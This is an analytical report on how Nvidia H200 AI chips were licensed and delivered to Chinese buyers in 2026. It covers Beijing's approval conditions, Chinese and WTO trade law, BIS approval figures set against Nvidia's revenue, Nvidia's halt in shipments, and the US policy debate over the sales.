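Within two weeks Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three people told Reuters, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Approval for the AI start-up DeepSeek followed. The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* reports that the industry and commerce ministries granted the approvals and that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the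 state planning agency, was still deciding the conditions, though only one person described the NDRC's role. Huang said that Nvidia had heard nothing about the approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

The January approvals are hard to reconcile with later reports. In July The Information wrote that Beijing "had not yet given local companies permission" to buy. Most likely, the four companies had permission in principle but no final terms. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) reported that in early February a national security review in Washington was also holding up exports, and that Chinese customers had stopped ordering until they knew what conditions they would face. The figure of 400,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Beijing was willing to admit.

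### How a company applies

The present system dates from July 2026, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), citing The Information, reports that each company must say how many chips it wants, why it wants them and why a Chinese chip would not do. Feng's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, had its own source for the decision to let selected companies buy. The application details come only from The Information, though they closely match the process that regulators were discussing in December.

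The NDRC must then approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (2026). TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) describes the same process for server orders. It isn't clear whether the industry and commerce ministries still give separate approvals, as they did in January.

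China might allow imports of fewer than 200,000 chips in total. This was a forecast by people close to the decision, not a quota, as officials were still working out the number in July. A total of 200,000 would be about 27 per cent of the roughly 750,000 chips that the American licences apparently allowed. The forecast was also less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026).

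Beijing also wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. TrendForce describes a stricter rule, under which companies may use the H200 only for training, but it took this from an Investing.com summary of a report by The Information, so the Reuters version passed through fewer intermediaries. The stricter rule would also be difficult to enforce, because a chip does much the same arithmetic in training and inference. Many companies also now train models partly by having them generate large numbers of answers and scoring the results, so training itself includes inference.

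Williams's *Nvidia H200 China purchases face new Beijing limits* observed in January that officials can tighten discretionary approvals without publicly changing any rule. They can also relax approvals this way. The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* reported that Lenovo and other suppliers told Chinese customers in August that they could order H200 servers again. No ministry had announced anything when the article appeared. Nvidia decided in November to stop shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, but the chips already in Hong Kong still need approval to cross the border.

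### Excluded buyers and the Hong Kong condition

In January Bloomberg reported that China planned to bar the H200 from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises on security grounds. The full text, in The Edge Singapore's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*, adds that officials would review any requests from these bodies case by case. It is unclear whether officials adopted the plan in that form. If they did, both governments now try to keep the H200 away from the Chinese military, Washington because it fears how the military could use the chip and Beijing because it fears that American hardware could compromise the military's security.

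The scope of the exclusion is unclear. Alibaba and Baidu sell computing to state firms and government agencies, and Bloomberg could not establish whether that would count as use in critical infrastructure. A state bank might be unable to buy an H200 but able to rent one from Alibaba. State ownership alone doesn't seem to exclude a buyer, since officials named university research as an acceptable purpose and most leading Chinese universities are public. Dozens of universities and research institutes had already bought or tried to buy H200s, according to a Reuters review that LexisNexis reposted.

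China requires most licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. Regulators have told companies that they can ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to The Standard, citing an August report in the Financial Times. Engineers on the mainland can use these chips over a network, so a company that trains a model in Hong Kong gets much the same benefit as it would at home, provided it can find space and electricity.

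TechRepublic put Hong Kong's installed data-centre capacity at about 581 megawatts. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 600,000 chips waiting there in November would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of each server. The companies cannot easily take the chips elsewhere because BIS has a presumption against licensing them for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Once Beijing rules out the mainland, a Chinese company has a reasonable chance of satisfying both governments only in Hong Kong and Macau.

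### The domestic-purchase ratio

A domestic-purchase ratio would require buyers of foreign chips to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips too. The evidence does not show that such a rule is in force, though accounts of the H200 policy sometimes treat it as one. At the emergency meetings in December, someone proposed bundling each H200 purchase with a certain ratio of domestic chips. In early January, The Information reported that Beijing was "expected" to mandate domestic purchases, while The Decoder's summary of that report said officials were still considering a quota. At the end of January, after the first approvals, Reuters wrote only that Beijing had discussed the idea. Reports of the July and August conditions do not mention a ratio.

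As of early December 2026, officials had discussed a ratio, but no report showed that they had adopted one. They may have written ratios into individual approvals, which nobody has published. The known conditions protect Chinese chipmakers in other ways, mainly by requiring an explanation of why a local chip will not do and by favoring local chips for inference.

Officials might hesitate partly because a shortage of domestic chips would also reduce permitted imports. If a buyer must take *r* domestic chips for each imported one, and *D* domestic chips are available, imports cannot exceed *D* ÷ *r*. Suppose that the ratio is one to one and that Chinese factories can supply 300,000 chips, an invented figure. Companies can then import at most 300,000 H200s, for a total of 600,000 chips. If a shortage cuts domestic supply to 200,000, the import limit also falls to 200,000 and the total drops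 to 400,000, a loss of two chips for each one that Chinese factories fail to make.

If the ratio counts computing power, measured by TPP, instead of units, a buyer would need 1.24 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs for each H200. The table also includes a hypothetical weaker Chinese chip with a TPP of 4,000, and a buyer would need almost four of those for each H200.

| How a one-to-one ratio counts chips | H200s allowed with 300,000 domestic chips | H200s allowed with 200,000 domestic chips |
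|---|---|---|
| By unit, any Chinese chip | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| By computing power, Ascend 910C | 242,500 | 161,700 |
| By computing power, weaker chip | 75,800 | 50,500 |

If China counted chips by unit, buying the cheapest Chinese chip would earn the same right to import as buying the best one. Companies could meet the requirement by buying poor chips and leaving them in storage. Counting by computing power would reward Chinese manufacturers for making better chips, but it would also favour imports of weaker ones. For example, one Ascend 910C would entitle its buyer to five H20s or less than one H200.

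Either version would tie American exports to American controls on other goods. Washington's restrictions on high-bandwidth memory limit Chinese chip production, so under a binding ratio they would also reduce the number of H200s that Nvidia could sell in China. Beijing could soften this effect by counting orders instead of deliveries, or by counting chips that companies had bought in earlier years, but each concession would also reduce the benefit to Chinese chipmakers.

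### The basis in Chinese law

The press reports do not cite a legal provision for any of these measures. The obvious candidate is the Foreign Trade Law, which the national legislature revised in December 2025, effective March 2026. The law has long allowed the government to restrict imports to protect national security, or to establish a particular domestic industry or speed up its development, and either ground could apply to the H200.

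The legal procedure for restricting imports fits the H200 case less well. Under the law, the Ministry of Commerce works with other departments to draw up and publish catalogues of restricted goods. Import regulations require publication at least 21 days before a restriction starts or, in an emergency, by the day it takes effect. For years the catalogue of goods that need an import licence has consisted mainly of used machinery and ozone-depleting substances, and AI chips do not appear to have been added. The ministry can temporarily restrict goods outside the catalogues if the State Council, China's cabinet, agrees. It has announced no such decision on the H200, and the NDRC, rather than the ministry, reportedly handles the applications.

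Procurement law could justify one part of the policy, keeping H200s out of government agencies. The Government Procurement Law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods unless these are unavailable or cannot be obtained on reasonable commercial terms. Since January 2026, domestic products have also received a 20 per cent price advantage when public bodies compare bids. The law does not cover state-owned enterprises. Accepting a subsidy does not make a private data centre a public buyer, but the authority that pays the subsidy can attach conditions to it.

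Cybersecurity review offers a firmer basis for keeping imported chips out of critical infrastructure. Operators of important networks in fields such as energy, finance and transport must seek a review before they buy equipment that could affect national security, and the rules mention high-performance computers and servers. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced that products from Micron, the American memory maker, had failed a review and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them. It questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip in 2025 but has published no such finding.

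China's formal basis for controlling imports is weakest for commercial purchases by private internet companies, which make up most of the demand. In practice, the NDRC's influence over data-centre investment may be enough to control these purchases. A company that receives an oral refusal has no written decision to appeal, and it will need the agency's approval again for other projects.

### World trade law

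China and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI of the GATT prohibits quantitative restrictions on imports and exports, whether a government imposes them through quotas, licences or "other measures". Duties and taxes fall under separate rules.

Oral instructions can count as such measures. The leading precedent is a 1988 GATT panel ruling against Japan, whose trade ministry had pressed Japanese manufacturers not to export chips below certain prices. The ministry argued that its guidance was not binding, but the panel ruled against Japan because companies had strong incentives to comply and the scheme depended on government action. In 2015 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against unwritten conditions that Argentina had placed on importers, such as exporting as much as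 they imported or using more local content. The complainants had proved these conditions partly with press reports and company statements. Under these precedents, the customs block and the NDRC's case-by-case approvals would very probably breach Article XI unless an exception applied.

Article III:4, which forbids less favourable treatment of imports in rules on their purchase or use, fits a domestic-purchase ratio better than Article III:5 does. Article III:5 forbids rules that require a set proportion of a product to come from domestic sources, but its wording concerns the "mixture, processing or use" of products, and a ratio governs what a company buys. Beijing does not seem to have adopted a ratio, so an objection under either article is hypothetical for now.

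China accepted a stricter obligation when it joined the WTO in 2001. Its accession protocol bars it from making import approvals depend on "whether competing domestic suppliers of such products exist" or on local-content requirements. Requiring a company to explain why a Chinese chip will not do is hard to reconcile with the first rule, and requiring a set ratio of Chinese to imported chips would break the second.

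The secrecy is a separate problem under WTO rules. Article X of GATT requires members to publish import restrictions of general application before they enforce them. Under the WTO's agreement on import licensing, a government must also publish its application procedures and the size of any quota, and should normally decide within 30 days, or 60 if it considers all applications together. The criteria behind China's approvals are general, and so is an order to customs agents to stop every H200, although Beijing could argue that each approval is an individual decision.

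China's defence is strongest for purchases by its own agencies, because Article III:8 exempts goods that a government buys for its own purposes from the rules on equal treatment. China has also not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens public procurement to foreign suppliers. The exemption does not cover goods bought for commercial use, and China promised when it joined the WTO not to treat the commercial purchases of state-owned enterprises as government procurement, or to influence their commercial decisions. China would struggle to use this defence for the ban in state-funded data centres, since WTO rules separately prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic goods.

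Several of these provisions also apply to American measures. Article XI covers exports, so BIS's licence requirement and its 50 per cent volume cap are restrictions of the same kind. Article I requires equal treatment of trading partners, which is hard to reconcile with rules that single out China. The 25 per cent tariff raises an issue under Article II, because the United States promised zero duties on semiconductors and computers in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996. BIS publishes far more than Beijing, but its apparent limit on each buyer is unpublished and may not satisfy Article X.

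Both governments would therefore rely on Article XXI, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the trade supplies a military or there is an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state judges this for itself. WTO panels have rejected that view since a 2019 case about Russia, and in 2022 they rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States would have a stronger case for controlling chips with military uses than it had for the steel tariffs. China could make a fair security argument for keeping foreign chips out of its military and critical networks, but it would have more trouble defending limits on ByteDance, particularly as it lets the company use the same chips in Hong Kong.

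A World Trade Organization ruling is unlikely to settle these disputes. The organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so either government could block an adverse ruling by appealing it. China's December 2022 complaint about the American chip controls does not appear to have led to a decision. The United States has shown no sign of filing a complaint about the H200.

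## What was approved, what was delivered, and the effects on sellers and buyers

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, and its tables marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". The House Foreign Affairs Committee made these tables public on 19 November. By then, Chinese companies had received perhaps one chip on the mainland for every twenty approved, and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

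The table gives the main counts by date. The last column shows what was limiting deliveries to the mainland at the time.

| Date | Chips | What the number counts | Who supplied it | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | More than 2 million | H200s that Chinese companies had ordered for 2026 | Unnamed people | American permission |
| Late January 2026 | More than 400,000 | H200s that Beijing had approved in principle | Three unnamed people | American permission |
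| 11 May 2026 | 3,444,160 | Chips that sellers had asked to export | BIS | Chinese permission |
| 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | Chips that BIS had approved | BIS | Chinese permission |
| Early July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Forecast of all the H200s Beijing might admit | Unnamed people | Chinese permission |
| 14 July 2026 | "Very few" | Chips shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | Kessler, head of BIS | Chinese permission |
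| 19 August 2026 | About 20,000 | H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received | Unnamed people | Chinese permission |
| 6 November 2026 | About 600,000 | H200s in storage in Hong Kong | Two unnamed people | Chinese permission |
| 6 November 2026 | About 10,000 each | H200s that several large internet companies had obtained | One unnamed person | Chinese permission |

Only the May figures come from government records. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) gives the exact number requested. Kessler's July statement, as Quaggin quoted it, covered "H200s and equivalents", so it includes AMD's chips. The August figure comes from a Financial Times report, which Moon (2026) summarised in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Those 20,000 chips are probably part of the deliveries in the November report. If "several" companies means three to five,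 the mainland had received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s through approved imports by early November.

### The buyers in the American records

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists nine of the approvals in the BIS tables. Subtracting the chips in those nine approvals from the total leaves 307,868 for other buyers.

| Buyer | Group | Seller | Chips approved |
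|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Group | Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing Bytedance Technology | ByteDance | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Tencent Technology | Tencent | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD | BYD, a carmaker | Nvidia | 4,000 |
| Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | ByteDance | AMD | 75,000 |
| Oriental Power Holdings | Tencent | AMD | 75,000 |
| Beijing DiDi | DiDi, a ride-hailing company | AMD | 75,000 |
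| Kuaishou | Kuaishou, a video app company | AMD | 75,000 |
| Other buyers | | Nvidia or AMD | 307,868 |
| Total | | | 879,868 |

The five Nvidia approvals add up to 272,000 chips, and the four AMD approvals to 300,000. Press reports such as 黃 (2026), *川普政府遭自家國會踢爆！半年放行近88萬顆AI晶片輸中 騰訊、阿里也入列*, also give the figure 272,000, but as the combined total for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The two totals match by coincidence, because theDOD-listed companies' total includes Tencent's 75,000 AMD chips and leaves out ByteDance's 75,000 Nvidia chips. For Nvidia, 272,000 is a minimum. If every chip for the other buyers came from Nvidia, BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips by May.

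ByteDance and Tencent each got permission for 150,000 chips by using two subsidiaries and two sellers. That is twice the limit per company that officials were discussing in March, which would have included AMD's chips in the 75,000 total. BIS may have applied the limit to each legal entity or to each seller instead.

The requests are harder to interpret than the approvals. According to Caixin, sellers asked to send 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its subsidiaries, so Alibaba got about 8 per cent of what they had requested. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS granted the requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full. Yet J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Both could be true if Nvidia replaced that application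 with a smaller one after learning of the limit. In that case, the 3.4 million figure may include abandoned applications and so overstate what Chinese companies wanted to buy.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one in four of the chips requested and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The ratio is weak evidence that BIS reviewed applications carefully. Alibaba accounts for about a third of the chips BIS had not approved, and a flat limit on each buyer would produce a similar ratio even if officials never examined an application closely. Some of the other requests may also have still been pending in May.

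### The smallest of four limits

A chip reaches a mainland buyer only if Washington licenses it, Beijing admits it, a company orders it and a manufacturer can supply it. Total deliveries therefore cannot exceed the smallest of four numbers:

mainland deliveries ≤ min(*U*, *C*, *Q*, *S*)

*U* is the number of chips Washington has licensed, *C* the number Beijing has permitted, *Q* the number companies have ordered, and *S* the number sellers can supply, all counted from the start of the trade. Raising any number but the smallest does not increase deliveries. If BIS had doubled its approvals in May, for example, Chinese companies would not have received any more chips on the mainland.

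Chips that stop in Hong Kong do not need to clear mainland customs, so *C* does not apply to them and their limit is min(*U*, *Q*, *S*). Chips can therefore accumulate in Hong Kong whenever *C*, Beijing's number, is the smallest of the four.

At the end of December 2025 Washington had not approved any H200 exports to China, because Trump had announced the policy but BIS had not yet changed its rule. Reuters reported that month that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so supply would have limited sales even if both governments had approved them immediately. In late January Beijing approved more than 400,000 H200s in principle, though it had not settled its conditions. Washington was still allowing fewer than Beijing because a security review was holding up exports.

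By May the positions had reversed. BIS had licensed 879,868 chips, but Beijing had not let any in. Beijing's total remained smaller than BIS's through the summer, when it let in chips by the tens of thousands. Officials had not settled on a final number in early July, but The Straits Times carried a forecast of fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said in November that sales were small because Beijing had not authorised imports.

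The formula can still mislead when applied only to totals, because both governments approve chips for particular companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that company A has an American licence for 75,000 chips and Chinese permission for 10,000, while company B has Chinese permission for 50,000 and no American licence. The totals are 75,000 chips licensed by Washington and 60,000 permitted by Beijing, which suggests that 60,000 could be delivered. But only company A can import any chips, and it can import only 10,000. DeepSeek may be a real example. Beijing conditionally approved its purchases in January, but it is not among the nine buyers that EconoTimes names.

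The four numbers also affect one another. In February Chinese customers stopped ordering until they knew what conditions would apply, so uncertainty about permission looked like weak demand. That uncertainty then reduced supply. In March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had moved production capacity at TSMC from H200s for China to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. Later that month Huang said that orders had arrived and that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers.

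### Whether the figures agree

The American licences should cover at least as many H200s as Nvidia has shipped. The chips reportedly in Hong Kong and on the mainland in November totalled 630,000 to 650,000. By May BIS had approved between 272,000 and 579,868 Nvidia chips, so even the highest approval figure is about 50,000 below the lowest count of chips reported there.

Later licences could fill that gap. In July Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms had recently won American approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI* (Ferreira, 2026) also covers the approval of ZTE, which is not on EconoTimes' list either. Three new buyers with 75,000 Nvidia chips each would add 225,000. The totals would then agree if Nvidia made at least 133,000 of the 307,868 chips for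 other buyers in the May records, which is plausible. BIS may also have raised the limit for existing buyers, since James put it at up to 100,000 in August.

Nvidia's revenue is much harder to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. Kress said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was charging Chinese customers around $27,000 for an H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would cover about 89,000 chips. The price predates the 25 per cent tariff, and a higher price would mean fewer chips. The revenue would cover 120,000 chips at $20,000 each, or about 69,000 at $35,000.

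Nvidia had also sold some H200s in the previous quarter. ServerNews puts those sales at 1 per cent of data-centre revenue. The company's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the sales came to no more than about $960 million, or some 36,000 chips. (Kessler had called shipments trivial twelve days before that quarter ended. Either Nvidia shipped most of these chips in the last days of July, or Kessler considers tens of thousands of chips a trivial number.)

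Together, the two quarters account for roughly 125,000 H200s, which leaves about 500,000 of the reported chips without matching revenue. At Nvidia's price, those 500,000 chips would be worth more than $13 billion. Reuters published its estimate twelve days after the October quarter ended, and Nvidia is very unlikely to have shipped half a million chips in that time.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips. A company records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so it would not count chips it was holding in Hong Kong while the buyer waited for Beijing's approval. Nvidia may instead have sold the chips to server makers outside China, which built them into machines and exported them, and Kress's figure may have left out these sales. Some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong through intermediaries without a licence. Reuters'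 two sources may have been wrong, or may have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese customers but not yet sent.

None of these easily explains half a million chips. The licences name the buyers, so it would be odd for Nvidia to ship so many chips that its customers had not yet taken. Figures for the duty paid would help settle the matter, because 600,000 H200s declared at $27,000 each would have brought in about $4 billion. Until the government or Nvidia publishes them, Kress's revenue figure deserves more weight than the estimate of 600,000, because she gave it to investors on the record.

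### What the trade has been worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's accounts since early 2025 show that sales of restricted chips to China have contributed little to its revenue since Washington first required a licence for the H20. The last column includes H20 sales up to January 2026 and sales of licensed Hopper chips after that.

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's total revenue, billions of dollars | Restricted chips sold to China |
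|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44.1 | $4.6 billion, nearly all before the licence requirement |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | None |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | About $50 million |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | Little or none |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | None under the H200 licences |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | Up to about $960 million |
| October 2026 | More than 100 | $2.4 billion |

The most damage came from the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers and could not easily sell elsewhere. When the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had agreed to buy. The United States permitted H20 sales that summer, before the H200 licences existed, but the trade did not recover. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress announced quarterly revenue of $57 billion. VectorShift's summary of the call puts H20 sales at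 about $50 million and attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

An unsold H200 is less of a problem, because customers in other countries can use it. If the H200 sells for $27,000 and earns Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 75 per cent, each chip costs about $6,750 to make. If Nvidia owned all 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, they would have cost it about $4 billion. That is close to the H20 charge, although Nvidia could recover much of it by selling the chips elsewhere.

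Buyers may have taken on part of this risk. Reuters reported in January that Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay the full price of H200s in advance, with no right to cancel. Nvidia replied that it would never require customers to pay for products they did not receive. Both statements can be true if delivery in Hong Kong counts as receipt, regardless of what mainland customs then decides.

Nvidia has left China out of its forecasts as a precaution, and investors could treat any sales there as a bonus. In its results for the July quarter, it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there.

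Those sales made up 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong brought in about 9.5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue. That works out at more than $10 billion for the quarter, over four times the licensed sales. The rest presumably includes graphics cards and other products that do not need an H200 licence.

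### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter again included no licensed Hopper products, and said for the first time that the company was "no longer shipping" them to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent.

Two days later, Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told CNBC that BIS had taken more than half a year over the licences and had imposed strict conditions and volume limits. The company also told the Washington Examiner that its limited shipments had been legal. Inquisitr quotes both statements, but neither explains the decision. As of early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department appears to have publicly explained it since.

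The simplest explanation is that China already had enough H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Even half the stock reported by Reuters' sources would exceed the 200,000 chips Beijing was expected to admit. Sending more would tie up money and memory chips that Nvidia could use in newer products. However, Nvidia could have slowed its shipments for that reason without telling anyone.

Politics may explain the announcement. Huang had resigned the week before while facing allegations about his personal conduct. The press and members of Congress were asking how Nvidia's chips had reached China outside the licensing system, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company while investigating the same question. The day after Kress spoke, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee announced that Huang and Lutnick had agreed to testify. An interim chief executive had good reason to give up 2 per cent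 of data-centre revenue before those hearings. This explanation is an inference from the timing, and there is no public evidence that the American government asked Nvidia to stop.

The halt changed little for the mainland in the short term. It ended the supply of new H200s, but Beijing's permission limited deliveries more than the halt did as long as chips remained in Hong Kong. If Beijing began to admit them in large numbers, the stock would eventually run out, and Nvidia's decision would then limit deliveries.

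### AMD's uncertain position

AMD went through a smaller version of the H20 episode. It recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges in the second quarter of 2025, after Washington required licences for the MI308, a chip AMD had made for China. AMD later received licences and sold about $390 million of MI308s to Chinese customers in the last quarter of that year, but it forecast only about $100 million for the following quarter.

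EconoTimes lists four approvals covering 300,000 of AMD's MI325X chips and five covering 272,000 Nvidia chips. But reports of deliveries to the mainland mention only Nvidia's H200, and AMD does not appear to have announced any sales of the MI325X to China. It also does not seem to have said whether it will stop shipping, as Nvidia has. In response to the records, AMD said publicly that it complies with American export law.

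The size of the approvals is surprising because exports of a chip to China are capped at half of its shipments to American customers. AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs in the United States to export 300,000 to China, which seems high for a chip that was its best product for only about eight months. BIS may have given each licence its own allowance, or AMD may have sold more of the chips than outsiders assume.

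AMD's shares fell 7.7 per cent on the day the committee released the records, while Nvidia's fell 3.3 per cent and the Nasdaq index fell 2.2 per cent. The records were probably not the only cause. Caixin's headline on the fall also mentioned a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price drops.

### Prices and substitutes in China

H200s became much more expensive in mainland China while legal sales were slowly becoming possible. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that by the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan (over $100,000) per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

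The increase suggests that weak demand did not keep deliveries low, since companies would not pay several times Nvidia's price for a chip they no longer wanted. But the figure is one person's asking price, and it does not show how many servers were sold. The memory shortage has also raised server prices worldwide. Washington had not yet allowed H200 sales to China a year earlier, so both prices come from the unofficial market. The tens of thousands of chips that Beijing has let in since then were evidently too few to bring prices down.

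The largest known purchases by Chinese companies in this period were of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that is weaker than the H200 and complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards, with a list price of roughly $11,700 each, or more than $35 billion in total. That total is about twice the $16 billion that all 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would sell for at $27,000 each.

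Large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 make sense for companies that cannot count on getting H200s. The card does not need the BIS licence that the H200 needs, so companies can plan to use it without waiting for approval. It is less suitable for training large models, but companies can run many smaller jobs on separate cards, and inference can often be split this way. Beijing could still intervene before the cards are delivered. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies to cancel orders for a similar product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

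Chinese companies also rationed the chips they had. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it was giving its own products priority over cloud customers. It also said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough chips. Others rented computing power abroad or bought through intermediaries. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland by indirect routes, but they did not say how many.

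Renting became harder in mid-November, when Washington began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Caixin reported on 20 November that Alibaba had lowered its short-term growth forecast for its cloud business because of chip controls. Six months earlier, BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for the company.

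## The American dispute: sell older chips or refuse them

The Trump administration and its critics in Congress both want to keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China, at least for now. They disagree about the H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2023 with less than half the computing power of a B200. The administration and Nvidia argue that selling the H200 under licence hurts Huawei and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The critics answer that selling it gives Chinese AI developers computing power, which is what they most lack.

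The split only partly follows party lines. Most Democrats who have spoken about the sales oppose them. Republicans mostly supported Trump's decision in public, while some lawmakers and staff complained in private, according to two people who spoke to Axios for *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The best-known Republican opponent, Brian Mast, chairs the House committee that oversees export controls.

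### The case for licensed sales

Supporters of the sales expect a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips to buy from Huawei, which then has a captive home market and more money to improve its next product. Jensen Huang warned of this protected market in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when Trump approved the sales, wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's inside China, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

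American exporters in general make the same complaint. The US-China Business Council, a trade association, surveyed members whose goods were waiting for licences, and 82 per cent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. Imran Khalid cites the survey in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The survey covered several industries, though, and an available substitute may be a poor one. Sellers ask mainland buyers for more than $100,000 for an H200, which they could hardly do if Huawei's chips did the same job.

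The second premise is that software makes it hard for developers to switch chips. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. A developer that moves to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of this code, and afterwards has less reason to come back. If that is right, selling even older chips helps the United States, because it removes the need to switch. Nextgov reported in January that some Republicans have argued the sales help control China's ambitions by making it rely on a powerful but second-tier chip that it does not make itself.

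Third, the sales bring in money. Nvidia's spokesperson said in December 2025 that they would "support high-paying jobs and manufacturing in America" (Szkutak, 2025, *Department of Commerce may approve Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). At about $27,000 each, 500,000 H200s would earn Nvidia $13.5 billion, some of which it could spend on research. A 25 per cent duty on that amount would bring the government almost $3.4 billion. This reason holds whether or not the sales hurt Huawei, but it is not enough on its own to justify them, because Nvidia's revenue exceeds $100 billion a quarter and customers elsewhere would buy many of the same chips.

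The last premise is that the United States keeps its lead even if it sells the H200 to China. American companies can buy Blackwell chips and Chinese companies cannot, and the licensing rule limits exports of each model to half of its American shipments. Supporters can therefore favour selling the H200 while conceding that it helps Chinese developers, as long as American developers improve faster.

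Sacks also defended the president's freedom to change course. In January 2026 he endorsed a social media post saying that Mast's bill to control exports "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", as Roll Call reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Democrats, by contrast, accuse Trump of using the chips as leverage in trade talks.

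### What China's refusal does to the argument

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced the policy, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." He was relying on news reports. He thought China had figured out the American strategy and preferred its own semiconductors. Bloomberg wrote that he seemed unsure whether the policy would work.

His remark points to a gap in the argument that H200 sales would hurt Huawei. An H200 takes revenue from Huawei only if its buyer would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip. Beijing decides which chips enter China, and since July 2026 it has reportedly made each applicant explain why a Chinese chip would not do. If officials apply that test well, they will admit H200s mainly for work that Huawei's chips cannot handle. China would then get the computing power it needs most, and Huawei would lose few sales.

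Supporters have two reasonable answers. The first is that Beijing's resistance suggests Chinese officials also believe the H200 would damage Huawei, as the policy assumes. The second is that if China refuses the chips, the United States has given away very little. The second answer rebuts the charge that the policy is dangerous, but it also concedes that the policy is having no effect on Huawei.

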